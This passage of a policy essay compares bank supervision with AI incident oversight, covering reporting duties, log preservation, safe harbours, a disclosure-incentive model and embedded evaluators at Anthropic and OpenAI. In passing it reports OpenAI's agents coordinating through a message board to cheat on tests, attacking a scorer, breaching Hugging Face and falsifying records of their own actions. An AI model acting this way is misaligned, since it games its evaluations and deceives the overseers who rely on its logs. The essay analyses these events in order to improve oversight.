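The agencies have also changed how examiners issue and close findings in general, and some of these changes are harder to reconcile with what happened at Silicon Valley Bank. An OCC and FDIC rule, in force since 2 November 2026, limits MRAs to breaches of banking law and to imprudent practices that have materially harmed a bank's finances or could reasonably be expected to (Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026)). Examiners can still mention lesser weaknesses as "supervisory observations", which the bank is free to ignore. The OCC has been reviewing its outstanding MRAs against the new priorities (Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins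 Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026)).

The Fed did not join that rule but has changed its own instructions to staff. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) permits a finding about a bank's safety only where there is a significant probability of significant harm. An enforcement action over an unsafe practice requires an "abnormal" probability of "abnormal" harm, defined as substantially higher than significant.

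Supporters make some good points. One commenter on the OCC and FDIC rule said that MRAs had moved regulation from public rulemaking into private dealings with individual banks. The OCC (2026) says it had never published its MRA manual before August 2026. Both the OCC and the Fed now forbid vague findings, and the Fed wants each finding to be clear enough for an ordinary bank employee to tell what is wrong and what it would look like once fixed. Any regulator that wants real fixes should adopt the Fed's requirement.

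The higher thresholds are more doubtful. With interest rates near zero in 2020, an examiner at Silicon Valley Bank would have struggled to show that a sharp rise was reasonably foreseeable, let alone that there was a significant probability of significant harm. The Fed's reviewers found that staff acted too late partly because they needed to accumulate evidence. Barr objected when the Fed issued the first version of its principles in November 2025, and warned against narrowing oversight (Orrick's *Fed issues new supervisory principles* (2025)).

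The rules on closing a finding matter even more to whether banks fix problems. Examiners at both agencies must now generally accept internal auditors' word that a bank has fixed a problem, if those auditors have a satisfactory record. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners did not conclude that the internal auditors were a serious weakness until May 2022. Under the new approach, they would have had to accept any repairs those auditors approved before then.

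Examiners also may not keep a finding open to see whether the repair lasts. If it does not, they are to issue a new finding or take stronger action. Banks therefore do not have to wait years for permission to close a finding on a problem they have solved. But a supervisor who stops checking soon after a repair will learn that it has failed only at the next examination, or from the failure itself. As recently as 2025, the OCC made an agreement with a New York bank that would stay in force until the OCC verified that the corrections were complete and sustainable, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Enters Consent Orders Against New York-Based Bank*.

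The number of Fed enforcement actions had been falling long before this. It dropped sharply in 2020 and stayed low under both Biden and Trump (Conversable Economist's *Is the Fed Taking It Too Easy on Bank Enforcement* (2026)). We can't tell from the count alone whether banks became safer or examiners became slower to act.

The reforms also address only part of the complaint about secrecy. Officials may demand less in private, but the public still cannot see the remaining demands or whether the banks have met them.

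### What AI oversight lacks by comparison

A bank that ignores its supervisor can lose its deposit insurance and then its business. No American company needs a licence to train or sell an AI model, so no agency can threaten to revoke one, although the European Commission can order a released model off the EU market. An AI company that ignored the White House task force would face bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. The Wells Fargo cap also has no obvious equivalent for AI companies. A state court could perhaps forbid OpenAI to run certain tests until an outsider had checked its containment, but only after a long case, whereas the Fed and Wells Fargo's board agreed on the cap without a trial.

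AI regulators also have no standing examiners. METR spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, whereas Silicon Valley Bank had 15 full-time supervisors at the end of 2022, five fewer than the Fed had approved. Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies, but they are there by agreement and have no power to order a repair.

The third gap is that no government has a dated list of every open fault at any AI company. The Fed could produce one for Silicon Valley Bank going back almost four years, so it could show when its own staff had failed to act. The public knows that OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' message board in May 2026 because OpenAI and METR chose to publish it. Bank supervisors can also compare a bank's loan losses with those of its peers over decades, while nobody yet knows how many control incidents are normal for a company that runs millions of agent tests.

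AI supervision modeled on bank supervision would also be slow. Supervisory staff spent more than six months on the memorandum for Silicon Valley Bank. In the OpenAI case, six months passed between the first notes that the company's agents left one another and California's lawsuit, and an AI company can release several models in that time.

AI regulators would have less reason for secrecy than bank supervisors. A published warning about a bank can start a run that destroys it, but an AI company has no depositors. Its regulator would need to withhold some trade secrets, and details of security flaws until someone had fixed them. After that, it could publish the finding, the deadline and whether the company had met it.

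## Proposals for following an incident through to repair

Most AI reporting laws require little of a company after it files a report. In September 2026 Zaheed Kara, writing for GovAI, an AI governance think tank, made seven recommendations for what should happen before and after filing, from establishing whose agent caused an incident to checking the repair and sharing the lessons with other companies. This resembles how bank examiners follow a problem until it is resolved.

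### From detection to a report

An organisation that finds an AI agent in its systems cannot ask the developer to stop it without knowing who the developer is. Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not reveal that its agents were responsible until five days later. Kara therefore wants more reliable attribution of agents. A developer could, for example, send all its agents' internet traffic through a gateway that labels it and keeps a record. An agent that reached the internet another way would not be labelled, so the developer would also need to search its logs whenever a victim asked. The engineering cost is probably modest. Companies may worry more that websites would block labelled agents, and customers may not want every site to know that they use one.

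Kara also wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. Microsoft never found out how hackers stole its signing key, partly because it had not kept the logs. OpenAI's agents falsified some records of their own actions. Matias and Zhang warn that models trained by reinforcement learning have an incentive to mislead investigators, and that there is no reliable scientific way to minimise this. The preserved data should therefore include records that the agents cannot alter.

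Storing logs costs far less than searching them. At about two cents per gigabyte a month, a common list price for cloud storage, the 50 petabytes that OpenAI is searching would cost around $1 million a month to keep. OpenAI was spending that much on the search every two days. The risk to privacy may be a bigger drawback than the expense, because agents' logs can contain customers' documents and conversations.

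Two more recommendations would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Such a rule would probably have required OpenAI to report the message board its staff noticed in May. Within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena (2026) similarly argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that it showed the need for better information-sharing requirements. Companies will have to state on New York's reporting form whether an incident involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, but they have to fill in the form only for incidents that meet the law's high threshold.

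Broader reporting would take up companies' and officials' time, and they would argue about definitions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found no consensus on what counts as an AI incident as of July 2025. The federal practices of October 2026 have since supplied definitions that a legislature could use.

Kara proposes piloting safe harbours for early and candid reports to address companies' fear of reporting. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from another think tank, IAPS, proposed protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggested that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. A safe harbour reduces the public's ability to punish a company, and victims may also lose out if the protection covers their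 lawsuits.

### When disclosure pays

The simplified calculation in the table uses invented dollar amounts to illustrate why protection and penalties work better together.

Let L be a company's loss from disclosing an incident, for example through lawsuits and lost customers. Let p be the chance that the incident comes out anyway, and F the extra penalty for concealing it. A company that discloses loses L. A company that stays silent loses nothing if nobody finds out and L + F if somebody does, so its expected loss is p(L + F). Disclosure pays when

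L < p(L + F), or equivalently F > L(1 − p)/p.

If p is 0.1, F must exceed 9L. If p is 0.5, F only has to exceed L.

California's maximum penalty of $1 million looks small by this measure. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent and concealment has no other cost, the penalty makes disclosure worthwhile only when disclosing costs less than about $111,000. Concealment can have other costs, such as the $148 million Uber paid to settle with the states. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover is far larger, but a company will consider the fine it expects rather than the maximum.

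Outside audits raise p, because an auditor who reads the logs may find what the company left out. Whistleblower protection can also raise it. A safe harbour reduces the loss from disclosing, but it works best if only companies that report receive it. If disclosing with protection costs D, and a company caught concealing an incident still loses L + F, disclosing has the lower expected cost when D < p(L + F). In the table, L is $20 million, and the safe harbour halves the loss for a company that reports.

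| Arrangement | Chance of discovery | Loss if the company discloses | Extra penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reform | 10% | $20 million | $180 million |
| Audits | 25% | $20 million | $60 million |
| Safe harbour | 10% | $10 million | $80 million |
| Both | 25% | $10 million | $20 million |

With both reforms, the necessary penalty is a ninth of what it was, and a court is much more likely to impose it.

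In the model, the company knows about the incident. OpenAI took 54 days to record the Medicare breach, and a penalty for concealment could not have sped up a report during that time. A heavy penalty might even encourage a company to look less closely, since it can only be penalized for concealing incidents it has found. The penalty therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor and keep logs.

The model also leaves out the victim. While OpenAI waited to tell Services Australia about the hole in its server, the agency bore most of the risk that someone else would use it. A company also doesn't always decide as a single body. Joseph Sullivan had his own reasons to hide Uber's breach, and the new chief executive had reasons to reveal it. Finally, one disclosure can start an investigation that uncovers dozens more incidents, so a company with many unreported incidents may fear the first report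 much more than the model implies.

### Investigation, repair and shared lessons

Kara would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. METR was able to investigate the Hugging Face breach only on terms OpenAI accepted, and the Cyber Safety Review Board could not compel anyone to give evidence.

METR's later work at Anthropic gives a rough idea of the resources an investigation would need, although its subject was how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or roughly half a year's work for one person. Twenty such investigations a year would take ten or twelve people, which a government could easily afford if it could find them.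 The company would also have to provide staff time and computing power.

After a report identifies the cause, the company still has to decide what to do about it. Kara's last recommendation is that developers plan fixes for failures, that someone make sure they carry them out, and that the whole industry learn the lessons. The follow-up matters because a first repair can fail quickly, as OpenAI's did in early July.

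A useful plan would state the cause, the change to be made, the manager responsible and the deadline, and describe a test that could show the repair had failed. An outsider could give OpenAI's agents new impossible tasks before testing resumed, then repeat the exercise some months later and on the next model. This would be the most expensive of Kara's proposals for a company competing with rivals, because it might have to pause a training run while waiting for the result. Legislators would also have to decide what happens when a company misses its own deadline, because without a penalty or a power to stop the tests, the follow-up could only record the failure.

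The leading AI companies already have an information-sharing agreement, but the Future of Life Institute describes it as limited to national security and public safety risks. It might not cover agents that leave each other notes to cheat on a test. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, accepts the general aim of sharing lessons. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published two months before the breach, calls for timely notification of the people who can act on the information.

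Companies lose the most by sharing lessons about how they train their models. Rivals would benefit from knowing how OpenAI trained the model that led the attack, but OpenAI removed a passage about this from METR's report. A regulator could still circulate a warning that agents given impossible tasks may attack the scorer and use a package service to coordinate. Other companies could then check their own systems for this behavior without learning any trade secrets.

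### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

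Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

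The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI agreements. It draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research and Transluce both study how AI models misbehave.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, under a pledge of continuing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
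| Scope | Models, safety practices and incidents, with roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk team | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | OpenAI's tests of model alignment; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
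| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | A public report on released models only; an unredacted copy goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Power to require repairs | None announced | None announced | None announced |

The restriction on Transluce would matter a great deal after another breach like the one in July. Most of the agents in that attack ran on an unreleased model, and Transluce could not publish results about such a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that a test of the finished product could not have caught the Hugging Face incident.

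Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four agreements but says they fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo can publish what OpenAI's staff tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused. By 4 December Apollo was complaining publicly. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

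METR's agreement with OpenAI is better suited to finding unknown failures. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, can contribute most directly to repairs because its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. But Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work, so the assessor most likely to change OpenAI's models may also be the least independent.

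The early results from Anthropic are mixed. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. The assessment is not a fair test of the narrower redaction categories Anthropic announced in October, because it began in August under terms that allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information.

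METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could only publish its view, while a bank examiner who reached the same conclusion could issue a finding with a deadline.

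Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The published disagreement counts against the idea that METR will endorse whatever Anthropic says, but the point about authority is harder to answer. A commenter on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* noted that METR itself had acknowledged that companies in that earlier exercise could leave silently at any time, and that it had set a relatively high bar for contesting their redactions.

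A law could keep much of what is good in these arrangements. It could require companies to admit assessors, forbid them to end an assessment because of its findings, and have the unredacted report sent to a regulator. If the regulator could order repairs, the assessors would not need that power. Companies would lose some control over their secrets. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both already sought significant control over publication because they worried about trade secrets.

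### Volume, expertise and candour

Officials might receive more reports than they could read. A summary of *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* gives an estimate that near misses are 300 times as common as events that cause harm. It also gives hospital figures in which 82 per cent of safety events caused no injury, or only four or five harmless events for each harmful one. The ratio depends on what people count. Even at 300 to one, ten harmful AI events a year would mean about 60 near misses a week. Two officials could divide these between them, spend half an hour on each, and still have most of the week left for following up.

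The number for AI could be much higher, since companies run millions of agent tests. Companies could group events with the same cause into one report and rank them by severity, although a company might also bury an embarrassing case among hundreds of trivial ones. American aviation manages a large volume of reports. NASA's voluntary reporting system for pilots and other aviation workers receives about 100,000 a year. NASA removes names before sharing the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. Removing names would protect an AI company less, because there are so few frontier developers that rivals could often guess which one had filed the report.

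A lack of expertise is a more serious problem than volume. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The Australian review led by PM&C suggests secondments and technical placements with AI companies. These would teach officials how the systems work, but an official who hopes to be hired by a company may be reluctant to criticise it.

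Governments could also hire outside evaluators, but there are few to choose from. METR investigated the Hugging Face breach and now has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic. If either company had another serious incident, a regulator looking for an independent investigator might find that the best-qualified one was already working there under terms the company had negotiated.

Companies will also still fear lawsuits under a narrow safe harbour like Australia's, which leaves them liable for the incident itself. They would prefer full immunity, but that would let a reckless developer escape liability by filing a prompt report. Kara suggests a pilot, which is a sensible way to find out whether the narrower protection is enough. Its organisers should compare the reports with what auditors find in the logs, because an increase in reports could consist entirely of minor cases.

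Detailed reports could also help attackers if they leaked. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* proposes giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public would learn whether the company had paused access to the model, who was investigating and when to expect the next update. Officials and independent evaluators would see much more, but exploit details would go only to people who needed them for their work. Anyone who withheld information would have to identify a specific risk, and someone would review the decision later. Under this rule, Anthropic could still withhold training methods from competitors but would have a weaker case for withholding them from a regulator.

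### Agents outside the frontier companies

Kara's proposals cover frontier developers, which can keep logs and employ people to analyse them. Matias and Zhang argue that this focus leaves out much of the danger. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available AI models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that copies itself between machines, and that the worm could adapt its strategy as it spread. A rule based on the computing power used in training could miss such a model. By early 2026 people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments.

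Matias and Zhang propose spreading the duty to report along the supply chain. For a downloaded model, the business that deployed the agent could report what the agent did, and the company that hosted it could preserve the records. They also want standards for incident reports and the analysis that follows, so that accounts from different organisations can be compared.

Extending all seven of Kara's recommendations to every business that uses an agent would be excessive. A dentist whose booking agent emails the wrong patient cannot commission an independent investigation. It would be more practical to build on Matias and Zhang's proposal for infrastructure that makes reporting easier. Small businesses could send a short notice through a common form, and officials could ask for more information if the same failure kept appearing. Frontier companies are still a reasonable place to start, because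 most of the known breaches of 2026 came from their tests and they can afford the work. But a criminal who runs a worm on a downloaded model will not file a report, so governments will have to depend on victims and security researchers to report those cases.
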